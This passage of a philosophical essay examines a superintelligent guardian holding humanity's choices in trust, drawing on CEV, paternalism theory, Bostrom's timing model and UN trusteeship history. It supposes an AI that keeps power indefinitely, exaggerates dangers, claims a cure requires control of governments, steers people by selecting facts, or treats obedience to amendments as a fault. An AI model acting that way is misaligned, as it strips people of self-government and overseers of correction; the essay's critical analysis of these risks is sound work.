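Intelsat's members could still bargain with one another when the time came. People under a regime approaching lock-in escape velocity might not be able to, because the regime could spend its first twenty years making sure it won the vote on the next twenty. An end date in a law therefore protects people only if those who want the law to end still have the means to end it.

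MacAskill suggests temporary limits on claiming or using resources beyond Earth. These might start only when AI begins to improve itself rapidly, or when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. New laws could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. He thinks such a clause could pass without much resistance now, because hardly anyone expects it to matter soon. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* replies that a treaty written today might be worse than one written later with a superintelligence's help. This is a strong objection to a treaty that divides up the galaxy, but a weak one to a temporary ban, because the ban is meant to leave the division to people who will know more.

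### Writing a world constitution

Suppose that in 2050 the world's governments ask a superintelligence to write a constitution, which it will then enforce. Its draft includes these clauses:

1. A parliament with two houses governs the world.
2. Every adult has an equal vote on amendments, and no amendment can take that vote away.
3. Nobody may design children to be incapable of questioning their government.
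4. Nobody may claim resources outside the solar system.
5. AI systems have the right to vote.
6. The superintelligence enforces the constitution.

No source analyzes such a draft, but the four questions can help identify which clauses it could make permanent. The first clause should be open to amendment, because a permanent parliament would rule out a loose federation of towns, government by citizens chosen by lot, and any other system people might prefer in 2190. Making the parliament permanent would also protect nothing that an ordinary law could not.

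The second and third clauses are the best candidates for permanence, because later people need both to change anything else. Making them permanent would still stop a generation that sincerely wanted to abolish voting forever from doing so. But that generation could hand government over for twenty years at a time, and the next generation could renew the arrangement, so it would lose only the power to bind its children, which it was never entitled to. The superintelligence should fix only the principle and leave the details open. People might reasonably lower the voting age from eighteen to sixteen, but raising it to ninety would effectively break the second clause.

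A clause can also be permanent in practice even if the law allows people to change it. If an amendment needed the support of 99 per cent of eight billion voters, any eighty million of them could block it forever. If a bare majority on a single day were enough, people could discard half the constitution in a panic. Requiring 60 per cent in each of two votes, five years apart, would stop most hasty changes while still allowing those with lasting support.

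The ban on claiming distant resources should be temporary, but letting it lapse on a fixed date would be risky. If it expired after twenty years unless renewed, a country with spacecraft ready could block the renewal and start claiming resources, and the scramble that followed might be irreversible. A temporary rule keeps options open only if people can also undo what happens when it ends. It would be safer to copy Intelsat and keep the interim ban in force while governments negotiated its replacement, with a majority free to end it at any time on terms that all could debate.

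Whether to give AI systems the vote is a harder case. MacAskill lists the rights of AIs among the questions that people are not yet wise enough to settle for good, and he would make any answer temporary. But granting the vote would be harder to reverse than refusing it, because AI systems could soon outnumber people and vote against losing it. People could end a refusal whenever they chose, but if the systems deserved a vote, the refusal would wrong them in the meantime. Giving them a fixed minority of seats for a trial period might leave both options open.

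The last clause could make all the others permanent. In the four-step method for enforcing a constitution, the original AGI checks whether the working versions still have the goal it started with. If people passed an amendment in 2190 and the original still had the goal of enforcing the text of 2050, it would treat the working versions' obedience to the amendment as a fault and correct it. An amendment would therefore have to change both the text and the standard that the enforcer uses to check itself. People would also need the final say on what the text meant. If they voted to let each region choose its own form of government, the superintelligence could otherwise rule that a region was a single household, and the vote would change almost nothing.

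## When may a guardian close an option?

Even a guardian committed to an open future would have to close some options. For example, a constitution should permanently forbid designing children who are incapable of questioning their government. A guardian might close an option because it endangers all the others, because a wiser humanity would reject it, because people have given it up themselves, or because keeping it open would be too great a burden. Each of these reasons is sound in some cases, but a guardian could stretch any of them to justify closing almost any option.

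### Options that would destroy the others

A war that ended civilisation would take away nearly every choice people have, including those of children who had no part in starting it. A guardian that prevented the war would close one option to save the rest, and the right to an open future plainly permits that.

This ground covers danger to other people, not risks that competent adults accept for themselves, because Feinberg would not let anyone overrule them for their own good. A guardian could stop a man from breeding a plague at home, but not from climbing a dangerous mountain if he understood the risk.

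But nearly every freedom carries some risk to others. A chemistry student may use the lessons to poison someone, people may plot a crime in private, and any baby may grow up to be a terrorist. A superintelligence could estimate these risks better than any government, so it would find danger in more places.

Suppose people have ten thousand freedoms, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation. Each risk seems negligible, but together they come to about 1 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over a century. If a guardian judged each freedom separately by the same limit, it would either allow all ten thousand, in which case civilisation would probably end within a century, or close them all. It would be better to limit the total risk and stay within that limit by the measures that burden people least. For example, the guardian might close the freedom to make any virus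 at home, which few people would miss and which probably carries far more risk than the freedom to teach chemistry.

A guardian can also make an option less dangerous instead of closing it. If a superintelligence could detect a new virus within hours and distribute a vaccine within days, a home laboratory might endanger its neighbours but not civilisation. A more capable guardian should therefore need to restrict fewer freedoms. People would have good reason to distrust a superintelligence that could run the world economy but said it could not keep them safe without banning private conversation.

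Some real dangers are also too small to justify the remedy, as in MacAskill and Assadi's example of a world government whose drawbacks outweigh the risk it removes.

How long a closure should last depends on whom the option endangers. John Stuart Mill thought that an officer who sees someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him, may seize him and turn him back. If the walker then condemns the interference, according to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the officer did nothing wrong but would be wrong to interfere again. A guardian could treat most private risks this way, by stopping people, explaining the danger and letting them go. It may keep an option closed for longer when the option threatens others, because those people have not agreed to the risk. The closure should still end when the danger does, so a ban on making viruses at home should lapse once good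 vaccines make them harmless.

### What a wiser humanity would choose

A guardian might also close an option because it predicts that people would reject it if they were wiser. The best-known proposal for acting on such predictions is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Fred has decided to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, so simply handing him box A does not help him.

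Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should work out the volition of humanity as a whole. This is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. He names three things that should make the system more cautious:

1. Spread: the prediction could come out in several ways.
2. Muddle: the person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone wants a banana only until he has one.
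3. Distance: the predicted wish would be hard to explain to the person as he is now.

The system should act only where the predicted wishes of many people agree. Where humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made, the system should leave options open and wait. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if people's wishes could settle on several outcomes, the AI should "not try to decide itself". Up to this point, a guardian would act the same way under his proposal as under Feinberg's right.

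Yudkowsky worried about "hijacking the destiny of humankind". He thought the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. But he admitted that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision, and that the programmers' choice of method might shape everything afterwards. He therefore intended the system as a starting point that would replace itself or shut down if people's volitions rejected it. He also expected ordinary voting to take over as people's decisions came closer to what they would want on reflection.

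One safeguard he considered was a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the project. But he doubted that people in the past should have a veto over the future. If Americans of 1800 had seen the America of 2000, he suggested, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

A guardian that acts on a prediction of someone's choice respects that choice if the prediction rests on an aim the person already has. Fred already wants the diamond, so giving him box B serves his aim. Humanity has no comparable settled aim about whether to keep national governments or live for a thousand years. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a version of Fred who is a hunter-gatherer, has never heard of AI, and needs years of education before he can say how one should work. Yudkowsky concedes that this Fred might develop in different ways,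 and that the resulting Freds would probably write different AIs. A guardian that picked one of them and carried out his plan would be making the choice for the real Fred.

Even if every possible Fred agreed, he would not yet have decided anything. As Millum's example of the borrowed pen suggested, a person's later agreement does not give permission beforehand.

A very reliable prediction also makes it less necessary to close an option early. Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that later people might regard with horror. If a mature humanity is certain to ban it, people will eventually do so themselves, and a guardian that bans it now only ends it some years sooner. Those years may matter enormously to the chimpanzees, but then the guardian's reason for acting early is the harm to them, which it can explain to people now, and the prediction adds little to that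 reason.

Yudkowsky suggested that the system should be slow to act on a predicted "yes" and quick to heed a predicted "no". For example, if our distant descendants will probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the system should not destroy the cheesecakes we have, but it has little reason to fill our lives with more. This asymmetry is sensible for a single decision but less safe for a guardian that makes thousands, because its vetoes can add up to a choice. For instance, a guardian that vetoes seven of the eight constitutions open to people has chosen the eighth. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the approach before he published, because building such rules into the starting design might make its mistakes harder to correct.

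Predictions are more useful as a reason for delay. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that warns Fred that his wish will kill him, then grants it when Fred angrily insists. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred. A superintelligence that expected people to regret an irreversible step could delay it, explain why, and ask again later. Yudkowsky thinks human friends should let Fred decide if he has heard their argument and still disagrees, because people predict one another badly and like to meddle. A superintelligence might have neither fault, but Fred's claim to run his own life does not come from his friends' faults, so it would still count against overruling him indefinitely.

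### Approval after the fact

A guardian might instead rely on people's approval once the option has gone. Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child are wagering that the child will later see the wisdom of it, and he called this later recognition "future-oriented consent". Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) made consent the basis of a general theory of when people may interfere with others for their own good. According to Van De Veer's summary in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), the person may consent before or after the interference, and it can be enough that they would consent afterwards if asked or given some relevant information.

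The obvious objection to justifying an interference by later consent is that the interference can produce that consent. A scientist might brainwash passers-by into approving of what he did to them. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that advance consent has the same problem. If a surgeon brainwashes a patient into agreeing today to an operation tomorrow, that agreement is worthless too, but nobody concludes that patients can never consent in advance. Chwang thinks consent fails in both cases because brainwashing bypasses the person's reasoning. He adds that what people thought before they were brainwashed should count for more than what they think afterwards.

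But children brought up in a cult had no earlier opinion. They grew into their parents' values, as the children of ordinary parents do. Chwang leaves open exactly which ways of producing consent are legitimate, and a superintelligence could exploit this gap on a large scale. If it abolished elections in 2050, nobody alive in 2190 would ever have voted, and nearly everyone might approve of the arrangement for reasons that seemed good to them.

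The best evidence that their approval wasn't just a result of the closure would come from people who still had elections and could decide whether to give them up. Such people could exist only if the guardian had left elections in place somewhere. The guardian could try to simulate these people instead, but then it would be relying on prediction again.

Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into the bag. You may be glad it happened and still demand payment for your ruined belongings. Consent means giving up that sort of complaint. By this standard, people in 2190 could be grateful for a century of peace and still hold that the superintelligence had no right to end elections.

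A parent's wager is also smaller than a guardian's, because it involves one child and the parent can usually relax the restriction if the child objects. If nine-tenths of eight billion people came to accept the closing of an option, 800 million would not, and the majority's consent would not justify closing it for them. Dworkin thought that others have a reason to interfere when someone is about to do something irreversible. By the same reasoning, a guardian has a reason to hold back when its own act would be irreversible.

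### Finding out for oneself

Some choices change people so much that it is unclear whose approval should count. The philosopher L.A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and also changes their core values and desires. Becoming a parent is a standard example. *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy* (Akhlaghi, 2022) asks when others may try to prevent such a choice.

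In one of Akhlaghi's cases, Adam is thinking of having a child, and his brother Charlie considers stopping him. Charlie might argue that parenthood would change Adam for the worse, that it is against Adam's interests, or that its expected benefits are too low. Akhlaghi rejects all three as general tests. Charlie loves his own baby, but Adam has a different history and might feel only fear and resentment. Neither brother can know beforehand how Adam would feel. Even if they knew what Adam would want as a father, it would be unclear whether those wishes should count for more than his present ones.

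Akhlaghi concludes that people have a right to revelatory autonomy, the right to decide for themselves whether to find out who they will become. He bases it on the value of helping to shape oneself. Other considerations can outweigh the right, so others may stop a man from going on a killing spree even if he wants to discover how it would change him. The right is stronger when a choice matters more to someone's identity, so stopping a woman from going to university requires a much better reason than stopping her from eating her first cheeseburger.

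Much of this argument depends on Charlie's ignorance. A superintelligence might be able to tell how Adam would feel as a father, which would make the tests that Akhlaghi rejects easier to apply. But two of Akhlaghi's considerations would remain: Adam's present and future wishes might still conflict, and he would not have found out for himself how fatherhood feels. So the right could still hold under a perfect forecast, although waiting would lose its option value. The case for the right would then depend more heavily on the claim that making oneself is valuable.

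That claim needs more defence than Akhlaghi gives it. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, point out that he argues for the right only briefly. They think it covers many transformative choices that it should not, and many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. But they accept his main insight, that people are justified in interfering with transformative choices much less often than they suppose. This more modest conclusion is enough to make a forecast of regret a weak reason for a guardian to close an option.

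Akhlaghi thinks even honest argument can violate the right, for example if it comes too early or too forcefully, or if the speaker pretends to know what the experience will be like. A superintelligence might really know, but its arguments could be so good that Adam never gets a chance to think for himself. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, Akhlaghi allows some advice that people ask for, such as factual information. This suggests that a superintelligence could reasonably tell Adam what it expects if he asks, and otherwise leave him alone unless he is about to hurt somebody.

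*Don't Tell Me to Change* (Silver 2026) defends a matching right not to have transformative experiences, based on people's entitlement to affirm who they already are. Individuals can usually exercise both rights side by side, as when one sister connects her brain to a machine and the other stays as she is. The rights conflict when a change affects everyone, as abolishing separate countries would, because people who want to discover what it is like would impose it on those who don't. A guardian could reasonably delay such a change until people had tried it in one region, or until those who did not want it had somewhere to go.

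### Options that people close themselves

Adults give up options all the time. A nurse who takes religious vows, for example, may use her freedom to give up marriage. A guardian that insisted on keeping marriage open to her would be overriding her decision about an option that belongs to her.

People may also ask for help in keeping a resolution. A gambler could ask the superintelligence to block his bets for a year, then beg it to relent before the year is up. Chwang reports Feinberg's view that we should follow whichever decision the person made most voluntarily, which here is probably the original request. Dworkin held that an earlier consent can prevail over later dissent if the person explicitly intended it to. Chwang doubts that this always holds. A man might ask for euthanasia if he ever becomes mildly senile, then want to go on living once he is. It would be monstrous to kill him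 because of his old instructions. So a guardian may hold people to a promise for a while, but it has much weaker grounds for doing so when the promise would end every later choice.

Communities like the Amish are harder cases, because parents there close options for their children as well as for themselves. In *Yoder*, much depended on whether children who left school after the eighth grade could manage outside the community. Suppose a superintelligence guaranteed a home, an income and the best teachers to anyone who left such a community, at any age. A woman who left at twenty-five could become a doctor by thirty-five. Narrow schooling would then do far less lasting harm, and the community could defend it more easily than the Amish could in 1972.

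The guarantee would not be enough alone. Some skills are hard to learn after childhood, and people can't use an exit if they have never heard of it or think only the wicked take it. *Reinterpreting right to open future* (2017) considers ultra-Orthodox Jews who give their sons no secular education beyond elementary school. The sons cannot easily have careers outside the community as adults, but their parents do not value autonomy and see no reason to prepare them for a life they disapprove of. The paper therefore bases the right on authenticity, on the grounds that such parents can also see its value. For instance, a father who does not value free choice might still agree that a son who prays only because he could not earn a living elsewhere does not have the faith his father wanted for him.

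A community could therefore raise children to one way of life if they learned to read and reason, knew about the offer, and had met people who had accepted it. A superintelligence could not make parents welcome a daughter who had left, so leaving might always be painful. It should avoid making the offer a bribe. If everyone who left received a palace, few would stay, and the people who wanted that life would have no community to live it in. The rest of humanity would also lose people who still farmed, built houses and nursed the sick without the superintelligence, and who could teach others how to live without it.

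### Binding descendants to permanent care

Humanity might try to close its own options by placing itself under a superintelligence's care forever. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill considered the similar case of a man who sells himself into slavery, and thought the law should treat the contract as void. We let people decide how to live because we value their liberty, but this man uses his liberty to give up all future use of it. Enforcing the sale would therefore defeat the purpose of leaving him free to make contracts.

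Some defenders of self-determination would say that a man may even choose to sell himself. We can reject permanent care without settling that dispute, because it would also bind later generations, and no defender of liberty thinks a man may sell his grandchildren. As with giving up elections, living adults could accept such care only for a renewable term.

A superintelligence could properly refuse a permanent appointment, even if every living adult voted for it. Dworkin's *Paternalism* defines paternalism roughly as interference with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own good, happiness or interests. A refusal made for the sake of later generations does not fit this definition. The voters could still ask for any amount of help, but they would have to maintain the schools and skills their children would need to refuse the next term. If they let these lapse, their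 children would be bound even without a permanent appointment.

### When choice costs too much

Keeping options open can also do harm. Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) that an extra option can leave people worse off even if they are free to ignore it. Choosing takes time, effort and information. It also makes people responsible for the outcome. Once a test can reveal a disability before birth, parents who have a disabled child may be blamed for something they previously could not have chosen. A new option also exposes people to pressure to use it.

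A superintelligence could remove much of the effort of choosing by finding information and handling routine matters, but the responsibility and pressure that come with choosing would be harder to remove. If parents could buy their children a perfect memory, a couple who declined might watch their daughter fall behind her classmates, and raising an ordinary child would slowly stop being a realistic option. A guardian that prevented such sales for a time might keep more options open than it closed.

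These burdens are a strong objection to keeping as many options as possible, but a weaker one to the moderate reading, which requires only a real choice within each important part of life. A guardian could let one of forty brands of toothpaste disappear without wronging anybody. It could also offer people a sensible default for their pension, as long as they could change it. A woman who finds choosing a husband too much of a strain can ask a matchmaker, but her strain does not justify a guardian choosing for her, because this is the sort of decision the right exists to protect.

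### Lives lost while people wait

The losses from delay are more serious, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has examined them for more than twenty years. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that every delay in settling space means a vast number of good lives are never lived. He also argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk that humanity destroys itself, because so many future lives depend on its survival.

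Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive, and reaches a very different answer. He compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch increases average life expectancy whenever

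$$(1-x)\cdot 1400>40,$$

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

This calculation compares only launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, he finds that some delay is often best. The best delay is usually only a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances.

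The main weakness of Bostrom's model is that it deliberately leaves out future generations, who are among the people for whom a guardian would hold options in trust. His 2026 argument, which gives them no weight, supports speed, whereas his 2003 argument gave them enormous weight and supported patience. A guardian that owed something to both present and future people could not follow either argument alone.

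Under superintelligent care, the superintelligence already exists, so the question is whether it should delay sharing its cures. Usually it should not. A guardian that withheld a cure so that human scientists could discover it would misunderstand its duty, because a cure keeps open the options that death would end. If the guardian could prevent all the deaths that Bostrom counts, a ten-year delay would let about 620 million people die. It could share the cure at once and still leave people plenty of other science to do. People who did not want treatment could refuse it.

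A real conflict arises only when a cure would also permanently close an option. Suppose the quickest treatment for ageing required a medical network that would also give the superintelligence permanent control over every government, and a version without that control would take longer. A week's delay might lead to more than a million deaths, but it still seems defensible because it would spare every later generation permanent subjection. A fifty-year delay does not seem defensible, because most people now alive would die to preserve a choice that their descendants might not want. The moderate reading gives no exact answer for delays in between, and people could reasonably disagree about a one-year delay, which might lead to 62 million deaths.

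They should also doubt that a cure for ageing has to come with control of parliaments. A superintelligence able to cure ageing could probably do it without that control, and a guardian that wanted power would have a strong motive to say otherwise.

### A rule for closures

No source gives a guardian a complete rule for closing options, but one could be built from these cases:

1. A guardian may close a minor option for ordinary reasons, as long as people keep a real choice in that part of life.
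2. It may take away a real choice in an important part of life only to prevent a greater loss of other people's lives or choices, and only if no milder measure would work.
3. The closure must end when the danger does, and the guardian must choose a reversible method if there is one.
4. A prediction that people would agree, or will later be glad, can justify a warning or a short delay, but never a permanent closure.
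5. Adults may give up their own options, but not those of their children or descendants.

The guardian should also have to prove its case to people who can check it, because the second condition depends on estimates of danger that the guardian could easily exaggerate.

The rule would sometimes require a guardian to let people make mistakes. Suppose a new religion spreads in 2120, and the superintelligence correctly predicts that most converts will be lonelier in ten years and will wish that someone had stopped them. The religion threatens nobody else, and its members can leave. The superintelligence could publish its forecast, answer questions from anyone thinking of joining, and help members who wanted to leave, but it could not ban the religion.

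## When would the trust end, and who could enforce it?

A parent's authority over a child normally ends at eighteen, whether or not the parent thinks the child is ready. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the UN's convention on children's rights counts everyone under eighteen as a child unless the law that applies to them sets adulthood earlier. Until then, a court can overrule the parents or take the child away from them. A superintelligent guardian might never have to give up its power, and courts might not be strong enough to overrule it.

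A right in trust is worth little if the guardianship never ends. Suppose a man leaves a house to his granddaughter. The trustee maintains it and keeps it empty for her, but every year he decides that she needs one more year before she can manage it. She dies at ninety without having lived there, and he starts saving the house for her son. She might as well have had no right to it. Similarly, a superintelligence could keep eight constitutions available but tell the voters of 2190, and later their grandchildren, that humanity is not ready to choose one. Each generation would give up its say for the sake of a later one that would not get to choose either.

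Individual children would still grow up, and if a superintelligence respected adults' autonomy rights, each would choose a religion, a job and a spouse on reaching adulthood. That part of the trust would end one person at a time. But a guardian could forever postpone handing over the decisions that people can only make together, such as those about the constitution, the use of force, and whether to keep the superintelligence in power.

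A handover could happen on a fixed date, after the wards pass a test of competence, or when they demand it. In the second half of the twentieth century, the United Nations saw all three tried on whole countries.

### Trusteeship over countries

After the Second World War, the UN set up a system in which a state governed a territory on behalf of the people who lived there. Under Article 76 of the UN Charter, the trustee had to promote their "progressive development towards self-government or independence", according to the territory's circumstances and its people's freely expressed wishes. The Charter set no date for this and left the terms of each trust to "the states directly concerned", which did not include the inhabitants. It gave most of the supervision to the Trusteeship Council.

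The inhabitants of UN trust territories included adults whom outsiders treated as children. Many people would say that the inhabitants were entitled to govern themselves from the start, and that trusteeship was a wrong that the UN was slow to end. Because it covered competent adults, trusteeship is a poor model of parenthood but a good parallel to superintelligent care, which would cover billions of them.

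### A fixed date

Italian Somaliland, now part of Somalia, was the clearest case of a trust with a deadline. The UN General Assembly approved the trust agreement on 2 December 1950, and it set independence for ten years later. The Assembly's *Date of the independence of the Trust Territory of Somaliland* (1959) records that the Somali legislature then asked for earlier independence, Italy supported the request, and the Assembly brought the date forward to 1 July 1960.

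A fixed end date prevents harm from a biased judge, because nobody has to decide whether the ward is ready. The date is arbitrary, as is setting legal adulthood at eighteen. Eirene White, a British MP, worried in a 1955 debate that a distant date might hold back a country that was ready sooner. Somaliland's experience suggests making the date a deadline and letting people ask for an earlier one.

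But a deadline does not make the guardian prepare people to take over. A superintelligence due to hand over power in 2100 could run everything itself until the end of 2099. People would then be in charge of power stations and hospitals that none of them understood, and most would probably vote for an extension, which would let the guardian keep power without breaking its promise. Intermediate deadlines would help, such as transferring the courts in 2070 and the power stations in 2080. The Trusteeship Council asked Britain for something similar in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania. According to Hansard (1956), the record of the British Parliament, the Council voted eight to five for a series of intermediate targets and dates, with Britain voting against.

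A deadline also needs somebody who can hold the trustee to it. Italy had lost the war, and the General Assembly had chosen its ten-year term. When Britain refused to accept any date for its own trust territory, Tanganyika, India's delegate pointed out that Britain had voted for Italy's deadline.

### A test of competence

A UN mission that visited Tanganyika in 1954 estimated that the territory could govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of conditions in the Trust Territory of Tanganyika* (1955) records the argument that followed. Britain first wanted the territory to have developed natural resources and a large body of educated people able to run the government. India's delegate, Rikhi Jaipal, who had been on the mission, replied that twenty-five years was long enough to train replacements for most of the 2,800 European officials. He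 asked Britain, which had offered no date, to propose its own if it disliked this one. France agreed with Britain that it would be dangerous to fix a date before a territory was nearly ready.

The next day, the Colonial Secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, told the House of Commons that a timetable was "wholly unacceptable" (Hansard, 1955). He added that the British government alone would decide which of the mission's recommendations to carry out. He had some support, since the mission's own chairman had dissented from its main recommendations. White was sympathetic to African political movements, but she thought it would be a very long time before Tanganyikans could manage their own affairs.

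Britain therefore judged the test and also controlled how people could prepare for it. In April, as Hansard reports, White complained that the Tanganyikan government seemed prejudiced against adult education, which she thought future leaders needed. Another MP, John Hynd, said that only six of the thirty branches of the Tanganyika African National Union, the main nationalist party, had managed to register. The authorities had ordered one unregistered branch to hand over all its property, under a law whose stated purpose was "to protect Africans from exploitation by unscrupulous society organisers". Running a party is one of the main ways people learn to govern, so this protection made the test harder to pass.

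Tanganyika became independent on 9 December 1961, less than seven years after these debates. The party's leader, by then prime minister, spoke at the ceremony (*Speech by the Prime Minister at the independence ceremony*). Under the mission's estimate, which Lennox-Boyd had called unrealistic, Britain could have waited until at least 1974. Political pressure probably decided the date, and Britain's conditions had probably been mainly a reason to wait. It is less likely that the country met them three times faster than the mission had expected.

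A superintelligence could probably assess people's abilities far more accurately than Britain did, but accuracy would not help if it chose the wrong standard. Suppose it will hand over power once people's ability to govern reaches 90 per cent of its own. They start at 50 per cent and improve by 1 per cent a year, while the guardian improves by 3 per cent a year. After fifty years, people govern 64 per cent better than they did at the start, but their score is

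$$0.5\times\left(\frac{1.01}{1.03}\right)^{50}\approx 0.19,$$

or 19 per cent. They could keep improving forever and only get further from passing.

Even under a fair standard, a guardian acting as examiner has a reason to delay. Everyone can see the mistake if it hands over control too early and a city floods, but nobody can see what people would have done with the lost years if it hands over thirty years too late. A guardian that wanted to avoid blame would always wait a little longer, and so would one that cared about preventing floods.

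A competence test would be safer if it measured only whether people could run their affairs adequately, if someone other than the guardian judged the results, and if people could take it by governing. Harold Davies, another MP, argued in 1955 that practice was the best test of local administration. For example, a province could run its own courts for five years, and the examiners could then compare its record with that of an ordinary human government before the superintelligence.

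### The ward's demand

The UN changed its approach in the General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960). The declaration said that a territory's lack of political, economic, social or educational readiness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It also called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of the trust territories, "without any conditions or reservations", in line with their freely expressed will.

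This rule would be absurd for a four-year-old, but it suits adults, who do not have to pass an examination before they vote. It also requires the guardian to explain why it is still in charge. The word "pretext" leaves a little room for real difficulties. If it takes two years to learn to run a nuclear reactor safely, a guardian could reasonably spend two years handing it over, as long as the training began the day people asked.

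But a demand counts only if people can form and voice it. A superintelligence could persuade them not to want independence, or break up the organisations they would use to ask for it, as Britain did with some branches of the nationalist party. It could also agree to leave on terms that people found hard to accept.

Something like this happened in Palau, a group of Pacific islands under American trusteeship. The United States offered it self-rule in a package called the Compact of Free Association. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Palau Islanders Vote an End To Last UN Trust Territory*, the package included about $450 million in aid. It also gave the United States responsibility for Palau's defence, access to land for military use in a crisis, and permission to open two bases. Palau's constitution required 75 per cent of voters to approve the package, and seven referendums fell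 short, the seventh with 65 per cent in favour. Observers whose report Cultural Survival published found polling day calm, but every voter they spoke to had felt under great pressure. Palauans approved the package in 1993. The Trusteeship Council suspended its work on 1 November 1994, a month after Palau became independent and the last trust ended, according to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council*.

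Every time the vote failed, Palau remained a trust territory. A trustee in that position can wait, while the ward has to choose between accepting the terms and staying under guardianship. The 75 per cent rule was meant to protect Palauans from a bad bargain, but it also prolonged the trust. A superintelligence would have the same advantage if its rule continued whenever negotiations broke down. It would be fairer for its authority to end by default, so that it needed people's agreement to keep any role afterwards.

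The three rules can also correct one another's weaknesses. A fixed date would set the latest time for the handover, but people could demand it sooner. Competence tests would determine only which powers to transfer first and what training to offer. If people wanted more time, they could renew the guardian's term, but only for a limited period, because they have no right to accept permanent care on their descendants' behalf.

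All the trust territories eventually became self-governing or independent, most of them well before Palau, so a trust with no end date can still end. But the trustees were ordinary states that had to deal with nationalist movements, the cost of governing, their own voters, and a General Assembly that increasingly opposed colonial rule. A superintelligence with decisive power might face no comparable pressure.

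### Help without authority

People might always need a superintelligence's help. They may never be able to design its medicines or understand all its warnings, in which case a guardianship that lasted until they became independent would never end. Disability law offers a way to separate needing help from losing authority.

Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they need to use it. The committee that monitors the convention concluded in 2014 that states should replace substitute decision-making, in which a guardian decides for someone, with supported decision-making. For example, a man with an intellectual disability might want to leave his care home for a flat. A guardian might decide that the home is better for him. A supporter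 would instead visit the flat with him, explain the lease in plain words, go through what would happen if he fell ill, and help him tell the landlord what he has decided. He may need this help all his life and still make his own decisions.

Hinton compares humanity to a disabled child, but disabled children grow up too, and under the convention they do not have to match anyone's intelligence before they can run their own lives. A superintelligence could similarly explain eight draft constitutions, answer questions about each for as many years as people liked, and carry out whichever they chose, without any power to choose for them.

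The convention also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, including regular review by an independent authority or court. These safeguards matter even more with a superintelligence, because an adviser can determine what someone decides by choosing which true facts to mention. A disabled man who suspects his supporter of steering him can ask his sister for a second opinion or find another supporter. People advised by a superintelligence would need the same freedom to consult a different system or to consult none.

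Supported decision-making is harder to apply when someone cannot express a wish. The committee says that others should then follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences instead of their best interests. Critics reply that somebody still has to decide for a patient in a coma, and that calling this support conceals it. Canada ratified the convention but reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making in some circumstances. Humanity, by contrast, includes billions of adults who can say what they want, so a superintelligence would rarely have an excuse to rely on interpretation. The main exception is people not yet born, whose options it could keep open but should not exercise for them.

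### Enhancement as growing up

People might instead try to become more capable themselves. Brain implants, for example, might improve their memory and reasoning until they could follow most of a superintelligence's work. This would resemble growing up in one important way, because they could check decisions they had previously taken on faith.

But a superintelligence would probably design the implants, whereas no parent designs how a child's brain matures. It could make people more intelligent and more inclined to agree with it at the same time. Many people might also refuse the implants. If handover depended on enhancement, people who wanted to stay as they were would have to alter their brains to get a say in government, which voters today have without any such change.

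Enhancement could therefore be a choice for those who want it, but not a condition of the handover. Requiring people to equal the guardian would also give some people grounds to rule others. If half the population became ten times as capable as the rest, the reasoning that had put a superintelligence in charge of everyone would then put the enhanced half in charge of the others.

A few enhanced volunteers might be very useful as auditors, however. They could read the superintelligence's plans and explain them to everyone else. Someone other than the superintelligence would have to supply and inspect their implants, or it would in effect be auditing itself.

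### Who creates the trust?

A duty to hand over power at a certain time is of little use if nobody can enforce it, and a trust is by legal definition enforceable. Bogert's *Law of Trusts* defines a trust as a right, enforceable in a court of equity, to benefit from property that someone else legally owns. A settlor creates the trust, a trustee holds the property, and a beneficiary benefits from it.

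Pike (2020), in *The Trust Model of Children's Rights*, doubts that parents and children easily fit the pattern of a trust. Many philosophers describe upbringing as a kind of trusteeship, but it is unclear who grants a moral trust, how the trustee is chosen, and who the proper beneficiary is.

These doubts are more serious for a superintelligence. A settlor can place in trust only what they own, and no company owns humanity's choice of constitution, so the superintelligence's builders could not be the settlors. All living adults together could entrust their own share of that choice to a superintelligence, but not their children's share. The superintelligence might appoint itself trustee. The beneficiaries would include people with incompatible wishes, many of them not yet born.

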